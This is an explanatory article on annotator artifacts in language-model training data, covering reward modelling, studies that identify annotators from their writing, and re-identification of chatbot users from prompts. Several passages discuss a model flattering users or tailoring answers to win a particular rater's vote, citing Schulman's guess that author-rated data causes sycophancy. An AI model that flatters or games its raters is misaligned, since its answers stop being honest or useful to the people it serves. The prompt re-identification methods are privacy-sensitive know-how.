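# Annotator artifacts: how models recognize who wrote or rated an example, and whether separating the two roles prevents it

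## Who writes and who rates the examples that train a language model

An annotator artifact is a trace, such as a favourite turn of phrase, that one person leaves in training data and that correlates with the labels or judgments this person gives. A model that picks up the trace can predict the person's judgment without learning the task. Researchers described the problem in the late 2010s, in datasets with thousands of examples written by crowdworkers. The problem takes a new form with chatbots, because the people who judge a chatbot's answers have often written the questions as well.

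Language models learn most of what they know from huge collections of text written for other purposes. Developers then shape the model's behaviour with examples made for training, and they need people to write or label many of these. These people, called annotators, may be employees of a data contractor, pieceworkers on a crowdsourcing site, or sometimes ordinary users who click on the better of two answers. For chatbots, it helps to distinguish the prompt author, who writes the message that the model answers, from the rater, who scores or compares the answers.

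### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose an annotator types "Hiya, why do cats knead blankets??" into a test version of a chatbot, and the model produces two answers. Answer A explains in two sentences that the habit comes from kittens pressing on their mother's belly for milk. Answer B gives the same explanation under three headings and adds tips for protecting the blanket. The rater picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one comparison, the basic unit of preference data. It records only that this rater preferred A to B. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense.

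A single choice between two texts is of little use for training, since the model may never produce those texts again. Developers therefore collect many choices and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this step for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became standard.

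The usual way to turn choices into numbers is a formula for paired contests that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course on the subject, calls the backbone of reward modeling. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]).

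If responses A and B have equal scores, the reward model gives each an even chance of being preferred by a rater. If A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it can give short answers higher scores for some prompts and long answers higher scores for others. Only the difference between the two answers' scores affects the prediction, so anything the prompt adds equally to both cancels out. A cheerful greeting in the prompt can therefore affect the prediction only by changing which kind of answer scores higher.

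In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot itself, called the policy. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point, so training maximizes the average of r(x, y) minus β times a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted, where β sets the strength of the penalty. No person needs to read the answers at this stage. The policy learns from the reward model's estimate of what raters like, and Lambert lists the annotator's psychology and culture, and even the interface in which they made the choice, among the influences on that score.

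This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now one of several stages in a chatbot's later training, according to the recipes that Lambert describes for 2026. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, takes a growing share of the computation, and AI judges supply many of the comparisons that people once made. The exact balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models is not public. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Where there is no right answer to check, as with tone or the quality of a poem, training still has to rely on somebody's preference.

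### Three ways to divide the work

We'll call the annotator with the cat question Maya. She opens most of her messages with "Hiya" and doubles her question marks, habits that have nothing to do with cats. What a model can learn from them depends on whether Maya writes examples, rates them, or does both.

Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts questions by whether a web search could answer them, and pays Maya to write questions of both kinds and label each one. She writes the searchable ones quickly, in a chatty style that includes the greeting "Hiya", and words the others more carefully. "Hiya" then goes with the label "searchable", so the program can do well on her questions by looking for the greeting, without understanding what a web search can answer.

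If Maya only rates, someone else writes the prompts she sees, so her greeting doesn't appear in the comparisons. Her preferences can still affect the reward model. If she picks the shorter answer four times out of five, for example, her choices push the model slightly towards brevity, but her wording doesn't mark those comparisons as hers. A "Hiya" in a prompt points to the person who wrote it, and that person doesn't choose between the answers.

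If Maya does both jobs, she writes "Hiya, why do cats knead blankets??" and then picks the two-sentence answer, as she usually does. After several hundred such comparisons, a reward model could predict her choices better by learning that short answers are preferred after "Hiya", whatever other annotators like. A comparison rated by the person who wrote the prompt is an author-rated comparison. Anthropic built an early assistant on such data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers wrote a message and chose between two replies at each turn of the conversation.

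The greeting matters in this example because it contains no request. If Maya had written "in two sentences, please", she would have been requesting the short answer, and any competent rater would have had a reason to prefer it. Real prompts are less clear, because someone who writes tersely may well want terse answers. It is hard to draw a line between reading a request attentively and catering to a known judge.

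### Patterns that come from the task

The best-known demonstration that a model can exploit the way people write examples comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build two large datasets for this task, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), researchers showed crowdworkers a sentence, called the premise, and asked them to write three more, called hypotheses: one that is definitely true given the premise (labeled entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that is definitely not true (contradiction). Because the label describes how the two sentences relate, a reader who sees only the hypothesis should have little basis for guessing it.

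Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, treating each as a collection of words and word pairs. On SNLI it found the right label 67.0% of the time, about twice the score from always choosing the most frequent label. They then tested three of the strongest inference models of the day, which used both premise and hypothesis, and scored them separately on the "hard" examples that the simple classifier had got wrong. The table gives the results for the best of the three, DIIN.

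| Test set | Always the most frequent label | Hypothesis only | DIIN, all examples | DIIN, hard examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 72.7% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 64.1% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 64.4% |

DIIN's accuracy falls by 12 to 14 points on the hard examples, so shortcuts contributed substantially to its overall score. Its accuracy on those examples is still far above the one third expected from guessing, which means it had also learned something about inference.

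Words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" were clues to contradiction, because adding a negation is a quick way to contradict a sentence. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long and often added a purpose or a cause. Entailed ones were short and generic, using "animal" for a dog and "instrument" for a guitar. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of this to the instructions. The worked example shown to SNLI's workers described two dogs running through a field. Its entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and its neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset.

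An annotation artifact is a pattern left by the way a dataset was made that lets a model predict the label without doing the task. Deleting the examples that contain the pattern is a poor fix. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a clue to those labels instead.

A pattern in the data also does not prove that a given model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this on MultiNLI, where the odds of a contradiction are still 2.86 times as high when "never" appears. They had one language model edit a suspected clue out of an example while keeping the relation between the sentences, had a second check the edit, and measured how far the classifier's prediction moved. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, depended on nine of ten such clues. RoBERTa, a closely related model, depended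 on six and did not rely on the signs of contradiction that BERT used.

Comparisons of chatbot answers also have artifacts, and length is a familiar example. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) exaggerated one surface feature of an answer at a time, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, to measure how much reward models rely on it. They concluded that standard training can magnify slight patterns in the data into a misplaced preference. But these patterns are in the answers, and most raters may prefer longer answers, so a model can learn the patterns without identifying the rater.

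### Patterns that come from a person

An annotator artifact is an annotation artifact specific to one annotator, a habit of wording that goes with that person's labels. Maya's "Hiya" is one, and it would disappear if she were replaced. "Outdoors" spread through SNLI because many workers read the same example, so it would very likely come back even if all of them were replaced, as long as the instructions stayed the same. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied annotator artifacts under the name "annotator bias" in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* and found, among other things, that a model could often recognize a dataset's most productive writers from their sentences.

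Testing a model on sentences from new workers will expose its reliance on one person's habits, such as Maya's greeting, because the model will fail without them. The same test will miss a task-wide artifact if the new workers follow the old instructions, because they will reproduce the artifact and the model will keep scoring well. In practice, individual habits and task-wide artifacts mix. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that much of what looks like annotators' bias comes from the instructions dataset creators write, and instructions can prime some workers more strongly than others. Gururangan and colleagues pooled all the workers in their word counts, so the counts cannot show how much of the 67% came from shared habits and how much from a few prolific individuals.

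When annotators compare responses to prompts they wrote themselves, their writing habits could reveal to the model who will rate its answer. For this to affect its behavior, the model must be able to identify the author from the prompt, a task known as authorship attribution, or at least narrow the possibilities. The annotator's tastes must also differ from other people's, and training must reward the model for matching its answers to those tastes. The model might then give one annotator short answers and another long ones because each wins that person's vote, whether or not it is the better answer.

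Who rates the examples can plausibly matter for other reasons too. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three collections of human choices and concluded that the preference a developer measures depends partly on whom the developer asks and for what kind of judgment. The collections also differ in many other ways, so the rater's role is only one possible explanation. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called the choice between asking the prompt's author and asking someone else "important and understudied" (quoted in Lambert's 2025 *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). He thought that sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the responses. This is an informed guess, and it concerns something broader than annotator artifacts.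 A model can praise a poem without any clue about who wrote it, but to fit an answer to a particular rater it needs some clue that the rater will be that person or someone similar.

The obvious remedy is for the developer to send each comparison to a randomly chosen rater other than the prompt's author. "Hiya" would still identify Maya as the author, but someone else would choose between the answers. No published experiment appears to have collected the same comparisons both ways and trained a model on each set. Readers therefore have to infer from evidence about the individual steps whether a model can recognize its rater from the prompt and fit the answer to that person, and whether reassigning the comparison stops it.

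## Recognizing the annotator in language-understanding datasets

In 2019, Geva and colleagues tested how well a model can recognize annotators in three language-understanding datasets. They had obtained the annotator IDs, which identify the worker who wrote each example. Workers on all three datasets composed whole sentences, so their personal habits could show in the text.

MNLI (MultiNLI) contains the premises and hypotheses described earlier. For OpenBookQA, each worker received a scientific fact and wrote a multiple-choice question about it, including the wrong answers. For CommonsenseQA, workers wrote multiple-choice questions connecting everyday concepts that the researchers had taken from the ConceptNet database.

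| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Average per annotator | Share written by the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 1,059 | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 65 | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 84 | 70% |

A few annotators wrote far more examples than the average. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, about 1,300 questions, and five people wrote most of CommonsenseQA. This happens because researchers usually screen workers, keep a small group who write well, and give that group most of the work.

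### Telling the model who wrote the example

Geva and colleagues first tested whether giving a model the writer's identity would improve its performance. They trained BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, on each dataset twice, once unchanged and once with the annotator's ID added as an extra word at the start of every example. Given Maya's ID, a model could learn that "never" nearly always signals contradiction when she writes it, even if it doesn't in other people's sentences.

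| Dataset | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.12 |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 0.0000005 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the ID had no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The p-value for the gain on CommonsenseQA is above that threshold, so the gain could easily be luck, although Geva and colleagues count it among their improvements. The gain on MNLI is about the same size, but MNLI has so many more examples that luck is not a plausible explanation.

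These gains measure only what the ID adds to the text. If BERT could already tell from the wording that Maya had written a question, adding her ID would hardly change its accuracy. A small gain may therefore mean either that the writer's identity doesn't help with the task or that BERT could already infer it from the text.

### Naming the writer from the text

To test how well a model can identify an example's writer from the text alone, Geva and colleagues removed the annotator IDs from the input and trained BERT-base to predict them. For each example, the model chose one of the dataset's five most productive writers or "other" for anyone else.

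They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose Maya wrote 100 of the test questions, and the model attributes 120 questions to her, 90 of them correctly. Its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of these, 0.82. It is low if either part is low, so a model can't get a high score by naming Maya every time or by naming her only when its confidence is very high.

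The F1 scores for recognizing the five most productive writers were between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA, the score for the most productive writer was 0.8. On MNLI, all five scores were below 0.5, which is low but may still be better than guessing. A model that attributed every MNLI example to the most productive writer, who wrote 9.6% of them, would have an F1 of only about 0.18 for that writer.

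People who wrote more examples were generally easier to recognize. The model had more of their sentences to learn from, and an uncertain guess is more likely to be right if it names a frequent writer. But volume can't be the whole explanation, because MNLI's top writer produced some 38,600 examples, twenty times as many as CommonsenseQA's top writer, and was still harder to recognize. One likely reason is that an MNLI worker wrote only one sentence per example, alongside a premise written by someone else. Another is that people outside the top five wrote 78% of MNLI, so the model had far more other people to confuse the top writers with.

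Together, the two experiments only partly support the idea that BERT infers the writer from the text where it can. The results on CommonsenseQA and MNLI are consistent with it. On CommonsenseQA the text nearly identifies the writer and adding the ID helps little, while on MNLI the text reveals less about the writer and the ID brings a small but certain gain. OpenBookQA fits less well, since its top writer was easy to recognize and yet the ID helped most there.

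### Testing on people the model has never met

A random split hides a model's reliance on its annotators' habits because it puts each annotator's examples in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues therefore used annotator-disjoint splits, in which no annotator appears in both sets.

They made ten splits for each dataset. In five, they held out one of the top five writers and trained on everyone else. In the other five, they held out a group of five people who had each written little. They compared the accuracy on each split with the accuracy on a random split of the same size. The table gives the differences in percentage points, and a minus sign means the model did worse on examples from the held-out writers.

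| Dataset | One prolific writer held out | Five occasional writers held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −0.9, −13.5, −5.8, +8.2, +3.1 | −14.7, −19.4, −12.4, −13.7, −23.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | +4.2, +7.7, −2.8, −3.8, +1.6 | −9.5, +6.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8 |
| MNLI | −2.5, −3.0, +2.9, +0.8, +4.6 | +2.5, −1.1, −4.6, −1.5, +0.5 |

The 23-point drop is the study's most striking figure, but it rests on very little data, since that group of five wrote only 0.8% of OpenBookQA, or about 44 questions. Still, performance fell for all five OpenBookQA groups, by 17 points on average, so there is little doubt about the direction. The CommonsenseQA groups were just as small, and their results varied so much between repeated runs (standard deviations of 7 to 11 points) that the individual figures are unreliable.

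For about half of the prolific writers, the model did better when it had never seen their work. This can happen because writers differ in how hard their questions are. A model will do well on easy questions even if the writer's style is unfamiliar, and it will do badly on hard ones for reasons that may have nothing to do with style. A single annotator-disjoint split mixes annotator bias with annotator difficulty, which Geva and colleagues separate.

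### Bias or difficulty

To distinguish the two explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, then 20%, then 30% of the held-out annotator's examples into the training data. Each time, they removed an equal number of other people's examples at random to keep the training set the same size. Adding a few of the annotator's examples should help a lot if the model was failing because it didn't know the annotator's habits, but should change little if the examples are simply hard.

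On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points, for each of the top five writers, including those whose questions had been easy from the start. The numbers of questions involved were small. For the fifth most productive writer of OpenBookQA, 10% is about 36 questions and 30% is about 108.

On MNLI, accuracy barely changed, so the differences in accuracy between its writers seem to come mostly from how difficult their examples are. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and its more even division of work among writers make the model less dependent on knowing each writer. After training on hundreds of thousands of sentences by 380 people, a model will find less that is new in the next person's writing. MNLI still contains some personal traces, since giving the model the writer's ID improved accuracy by 1.6 points, but they matter much less.

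This check covered only the prolific writers, so nobody knows how much of the 23-point drop on occasional writers' questions was due to unfamiliar habits and how much to harder questions. The comparison was also biased against the occasional writers, because in a random split of OpenBookQA, about half of the test questions come from five people whose questions also make up much of the training set.

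### Later tests on other data

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) took up the idea almost at once in *Adversarial NLI*. They paid workers to write hypotheses that would fool an inference model, over three rounds with increasingly strong models. They reserved some "exclusive" workers whose examples went only into the test set. They called the difference between these workers and the rest negligible, but their results suggest a modest difference.

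| Model and training data | Whole test set | Exclusive workers only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, older datasets only | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| BERT, plus all three new rounds | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| RoBERTa, older datasets only | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| RoBERTa, plus all three new rounds and a fact-checking dataset | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Models that had seen none of the new data did equally well on the whole test set and on the exclusive workers' examples, so those examples were not harder for them. The gap appeared only after the models trained on the other workers' writing, and it was between 3 and 5 points for every model that trained on all three rounds. The gap understates the effect, because the whole test set includes the exclusive workers' examples.

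A test on questions about video clips gave larger and messier differences. In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied TVQA, a set of about 152,500 multiple-choice questions that 1,413 annotators wrote about scenes from television shows. RoBERTa, given only the questions and answer choices without the video or its subtitles, chose the right answer out of five 48.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

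They then took the ten most productive annotators and tested the model on each one's examples after training it on the other nine. The model had scored 50.6% when all ten were in its training data. Accuracy was lower than that for nine of the ten, by as much as 20.6 points, and 23.2 points higher for the other. But the 50.6% is an average over all ten people, so this comparison has the same flaw as a single annotator-disjoint split. It doesn't separate the effect of an unfamiliar annotator from the difficulty of that annotator's examples.

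For a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues also trained a separate model on 1,980 questions from each annotator and tested it on that annotator's other questions. The annotator behind the 20.6-point drop is hard to predict either way, with accuracy of only 24.6% after training on that person's own questions and about 30% after training on the other nine people's. For the annotator behind the 23-point rise, accuracy was 90.0% when the model had trained on that person's questions and about 74% when it had not. For a third annotator, whose reported drop was only 1.7 points, the same comparison gives a drop from 64.5% to about 49%. Training on the same person's questions therefore helps for some annotators and not for others, but they are not the ones the headline figures suggest.

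*Cascading Biases* (Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar, 2022), a later study, found no effect from unfamiliar writers as such. The researchers collected 1,225 reading-comprehension questions from 73 annotators and asked each to write no more than 32. They describe their results as a replication of Geva and colleagues, yet their models averaged 87.5% accuracy both on annotator-disjoint splits with randomly chosen people and on ordinary random splits. Accuracy fell to about 85% on average when the models trained on annotators who took shortcuts, such as copying wording from the passage. The cap on questions per person may explain why unfamiliar writers did no harm, but the models also trained on only 330 to 415 questions, which gave them little chance to learn anybody's habits.

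### Who keeps annotators apart

Geva and colleagues recommended that dataset makers use different annotators for the training and test sets. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) followed this advice in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, a later paper presenting a dataset of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. They used 23 question writers for training and six others for testing. They also limited how many questions one person could write, kept recruiting new workers, and repeatedly retrained a set of models to reject questions that followed a familiar pattern. Yang and colleagues also recommended separate annotators for video question datasets.

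In 2025, keeping the annotators in the training and test data separate was common in work on predicting how individual people will judge a text, but still far from universal. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) uses one split that separates texts and another that separates annotators, because predicting a known person's view of a new text is a different task from predicting a stranger's. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) also includes a split that keeps each annotator in a single part of the data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition on learning from annotators' disagreements, lists among the competition's limitations that every annotator in the test sets had also appeared in training.

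These splits separate people who judged texts, whereas the annotators in Geva's experiments wrote them. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) tested a split by writer. Its anxiety detector for social media posts reached an F1 of 89.3% on users who were not in its training data, and scored only about 0.7 points higher when the same users appeared in both the training and test data. Keeping writers apart is a sensible precaution, but the size of the error it prevents varies greatly between datasets.

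### Style or subject matter

None of Geva's three experiments can separate a writer's style from their subject. This matters most for CommonsenseQA, where recognition was best. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) asked workers to write several questions about one source concept, each with a different related concept as the right answer. If a worker writes about "river" and some of her questions land in the training data and one in the test data, a model can attribute the test question to her by the word "river" without learning anything about how she writes. The same overlap could explain part of the jump in accuracy when Geva and colleagues moved a person's questions into the training data.

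The cleanest way to rule this out is to have several people write about the same thing. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used a dataset in which four annotators had labeled the same premise-hypothesis pairs and explained each label in their own words. They trained classifiers to identify the annotator on 250 pairs and tested them on 250 others. A classifier that used only surface habits, such as length, hedging words and quotation marks, identified the annotator from one label and explanation 50.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

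A classifier that worked from the meaning of the whole example did worse, at 41.9%, because most of that meaning came from the pair itself. Chen and colleagues then removed much of the shared content. They represented the pair as a list of numbers, x, and the annotator's label and explanation as another, a, both scaled to length one, and computed

a − (a · x) x.

This subtracts the part of *a* that points in the same direction as *x* and leaves what the annotator added. Accuracy rose to 56.5%. Averaging 50 of one person's annotations before identifying the annotator raised it to 96.4%.

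So people leave a recognizable trace when the subject is fixed, but it is faint in a single example. BERT did much better than this from single CommonsenseQA questions, even with more people to choose from. The repeated concepts probably helped, and the comparison is loose because the tasks differ. The trace that Chen and colleagues found also reflects more than style, because the four people chose the labels at different rates and the classifier that reached 56.5% was given the labels.

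The distinction matters less for a model that is guessing who will rate its answer. If Maya is the only annotator who keeps asking about cats, a question about cats identifies her as reliably as "Hiya" does.

### From writing questions to rating answers

Geva and colleagues measured separately whether a writer's identity is useful and whether a model can recognize it. They trained one BERT model to identify annotators and another to answer questions, and no experiment showed the second model inferring who wrote a question and using that to answer it. The second model may not need to identify the writer. If it has learned to expect a certain answer after "Hiya", it benefits from Maya's habit without any representation of Maya herself. The follow-up with moved examples comes closest to showing such a benefit, because there the model was doing the actual task. BERT-base is also very small by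 current standards, so its recognition scores probably understate what a current model could achieve on the same text.

The bigger gap is between the jobs. The workers behind these datasets wrote examples with a correct answer, and none of them chose between two chatbot replies. An OpenBookQA worker wrote the question *and* the wrong answers, so personal habits could mark the very options that the model had to choose from. When an annotator rates a chatbot, the model writes both answers, and the annotator's own wording appears only in the prompt. (Whether a rater's ID helps to predict that person's preferences is a separate matter, which researchers have tested on ratings.)

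The TVQA results suggest that this difference is large. When Yang and colleagues showed RoBERTa only the five answers, without the question or the video, it picked the right one 46.6% of the time. Adding the question raised accuracy to 48.9%. Nearly all of what the model could exploit was in the answers, which the annotator does not write in a chatbot comparison.

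## Recognizing people from the prompts they write to chatbots

Prompts are short, so a model has little text to recognize their author from. Maya's question about cats and blankets has six words, and someone who wants a bug fixed or an email shortened types a sentence or two. Most research on authorship attribution has used essays, novels, blog posts or news articles, where writers have hundreds of words in which to show their habits. Two studies from 2026 tested whether short prompts still identify their writers. Both used WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party interface.

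### Picking one author out of hundreds

*PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) uses only the first message of each conversation, because users tend to pick up a chatbot's vocabulary as they go on. Its dataset contains 20 prompts from each of 1,034 heavy users, all in English and 10 to 2,000 characters long, and excludes prompts that were only code or a web address. Half of the 20,680 prompts had no more than 98 characters (fewer than twenty words).

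In the main test, the classifier chooses from a fixed list of people that always includes the true author (a closed-set test). In each of five rounds, the list held about 830 people. The classifier trained on 16 prompts from each person and then had to attribute two new prompts per person. The best system ranked the right person first for 64.2% of these new prompts and in its top five for 79.3%. Random guessing would be right about once in 830 attempts.

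The systems differed in which features of a prompt they used.

| What the classifier used | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|
| Single words and word pairs | 63.0% |
| Short sequences of characters | 54.2% |
| Sentence embedding | 52.4% |
| Ten measures of style | 24.9% |
| Words and embedding combined | 64.2% |

The word-based system describes each prompt by a long list of weights, one for each word or word pair in its vocabulary. In the usual form of this method, the weight is

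log(1 + times the word appears in the prompt) × log(number of prompts / number of prompts containing the word).

A rare word such as "knead" therefore counts for much more than "why". The sentence embedding is a list of 768 numbers that a neural network computes from the whole prompt. Its developers trained it for search, where "fix this paragraph" and "could you correct the passage below" should get similar embeddings, so the embedding loses much of the difference in phrasing that would distinguish two people who want the same thing.

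Patel and colleagues conclude that word choice identifies a person more than the content of their requests does. Their word counts can't fully support this because, as in CommonsenseQA, they reflect the topic as well as the writer's habits. The ten measures of style, which include average word length and the shares of punctuation and capital letters, are less affected by topic. They identified the right person a quarter of the time, which is about 200 times better than guessing but far below the word-based result.

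Repeated prompts are a bigger worry, because the study chose the users with the most prompts and its filters did not remove repeats. Some of the busiest accounts in a collection like WildChat are probably scripts that repeatedly send one template with a detail changed. A classifier can attribute those prompts to the right account by matching the template, without recognizing how a person writes. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) manually examined conversations from a later release of WildChat in which different users began or ended with the same 50 characters. Most of these conversations came from automated bots. It is unknown how much of the 64.2% depends on repetition.

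The study also shows how accuracy changes with the number of people on the list and the number of prompts from each person. These results are for the word-based system.

| People in the pool | 5 prompts each | 10 prompts each | 20 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.0% | 66.9% | 76.9% |
| 300 | 44.2% | 62.3% | 70.2% |
| 1,034 | 38.7% | 57.3% | 62.3% |

Using 20 prompts per person instead of five adds more than 20 points in every row. Making the pool of people ten times larger subtracts about 15 points when there are 20 prompts per person. So the number of prompts per person matters at least as much as the number of people, within the range Patel and colleagues tried.

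### Telling a known author from a stranger

A closed-set test doesn't measure whether a system can tell that a prompt came from someone who isn't on the list. To test this, Patel and colleagues used the roughly 200 people they had left out of each round. They averaged each known person's training prompts into a profile and measured how similar new prompts were to it. A known person's prompt was scored against that person's profile, while a stranger's prompt was scored against whichever profile it resembled most. The system accepted any prompt that scored above a threshold.

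Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more known people. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts strangers' prompts as often as it wrongly rejects genuine ones. It is 0 for a perfect system and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. The word-based system had an equal error rate of 0.381, so at that threshold it accepted 38% of the strangers' prompts and rejected 38% of the genuine ones. The combined system, which had been the best at naming people, did worse, at 0.421. With a threshold strict enough to accept only 1% of strangers' prompts, the word-based system recognized 16.6% of the genuine ones.

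The design of the test explains much of the gap between these results and the 64.2%. A stranger's prompt is compared with about 830 profiles and will often match one of them fairly closely by chance. A genuine prompt has only one correct profile to match, and if it is 98 characters long, it may share few words with that profile. In the closed-set test, even a weak match is enough to identify the author if all the other profiles match less well.

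Which result matters more depends on who might have written the prompt. The closed-set test resembles the stage when a developer collects feedback from a fixed group of raters who write their own prompts, since every prompt comes from someone in that group. Once the chatbot is in public use, nearly every prompt comes from someone outside the group.

### Linking anonymous conversations

Some companies relay their customers' prompts to a chatbot provider and withhold names and internet addresses, but the provider still receives the text. Pham and colleagues built a benchmark called PromptAnonBench to test whether the provider could match that text to older conversations from its registered users. The benchmark is built from more than 175,000 conversations. About 172,500 come from 25,357 WildChat users, and another 4,000 or so come from SWE-Chat, a collection in which 146 software developers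 give instructions to AI coding agents.

They removed the chatbot's replies, leaving only what the user wrote. They also deleted repeated conversations and, in the coding data, file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names. Then they sorted the conversations by date, treated the latest quarter as anonymous and used the earlier ones as the provider's records. An embedding model from Google turned each conversation into 3,072 numbers. The simplest method attributed an anonymous conversation to the user who wrote the most similar one on record.

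This is an open-set test, because some people in the latest quarter had no earlier conversations and the correct answer for them is "nobody on record". The method attributes a conversation to someone only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Pham and colleagues scored the results by person rather than by conversation. A known user counts as re-identified if the method attributes at least one of their conversations correctly, and a newcomer counts as falsely accepted if it attributes at least one of theirs to anyone.

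With the threshold set to falsely accept no more than 10% of newcomers, the methods re-identified about 50% to 75% of the known SWE-Chat users, but only up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. Random matching re-identified at most 5% of known users in SWE-Chat and 1% in WildChat. The SWE-Chat result is based on about 30 people, so one person changes the rate by more than three percentage points. The WildChat result is based on 500 to 1,500 people, depending on which months served as the provider's records. Both results were worse when those records were older.

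Several differences between the collections make the developers easier to recognize. Each developer had about 27 conversations, compared with seven for each WildChat user, and there were far fewer developers to tell apart. Many probably also worked on the same software for weeks, and deleting a project's name doesn't hide what the project is about. When a conversation had no username, Pham and colleagues identified the person by the code repository if only one person was associated with it, so recognizing the project was the same as recognizing the person.

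PromptAnonBench's 10% for WildChat and PromptPrint's 64.2% are not directly comparable, so the gap between them does not show that the studies contradict each other. PromptPrint attributes single prompts and always has the right name on its list. A method tested on PromptAnonBench must also reject people who are not on the list, which is much harder, but it needs only one success per person, which is easier. If a method had a 10% chance of linking any one conversation, and the chances were independent, it would link at least one of 20 conversations for 88% of people (1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88). PromptAnonBench also removes repeated conversations and tests on later months, while PromptPrint describes neither step. PromptAnonBench's WildChat users include many who left only a few conversations, whereas everyone in PromptPrint supplied 20 prompts. Some of these differences raise PromptAnonBench's figure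 relative to PromptPrint's and others lower it, and no simple correction converts one into the other.

### What rewriting hides

If personal wording identifies people, a developer could rewrite each prompt before a model trains on it. Patel and colleagues tried three ways of disguising the test prompts without changing the classifier. Replacing up to 30% of the adjectives and adverbs with synonyms had almost no effect on accuracy. Swapping 20% of the letters for look-alikes from other alphabets lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 58.8%, and having a language model paraphrase the entire prompt lowered it to 42.9%.

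Accuracy under paraphrase was 42.9%, two thirds of the original and still about 350 times better than guessing, which contradicts Patel and colleagues' statement that the fingerprint "vanishes entirely". The classifier did lose the ability to separate known people from strangers. The equal error rate rose to 0.703, which is worse than chance, because paraphrased prompts resembled their own writers' profiles less than strangers' prompts resembled the profile closest to them. The classifier had trained only on original prompts. Someone who expected paraphrasing could train on paraphrased prompts and might recover part of the loss, though Patel and colleagues did not try this.

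The defences tested in PromptAnonBench were even less effective. StyleRemix was used to shift every prompt towards a formal register and the active voice. A scrubber from the service OpenAnonymity replaced names with placeholders such as "[PERSON_1]" and removed emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases. Neither substantially changed how many people the simplest method re-identified. A third defence replaced words at random under a formal privacy guarantee. It damaged the coding conversations so badly that a language model judge rated more than half of them unusable, yet the simplest method still re-identified about 40% to 50% of the developers.

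Part of the explanation is that one link is enough, so a defence has to work on every conversation a person has. The rest comes from the difference between style and topic. Suppose a scrubber changes Maya's prompt to "Why do cats knead blankets?" It has removed the greeting and the doubled question mark, which are matters of style, but it has to keep the cats, or the chatbot would answer a different question. PromptPrint's best system relied heavily on exact words, so rewording the prompts made it less accurate. PromptAnonBench matched conversations by embeddings, which respond to meaning and largely ignore wording. This made embeddings *less* accurate than word counts in PromptPrint, but it also makes them hard to fool by changing the style.

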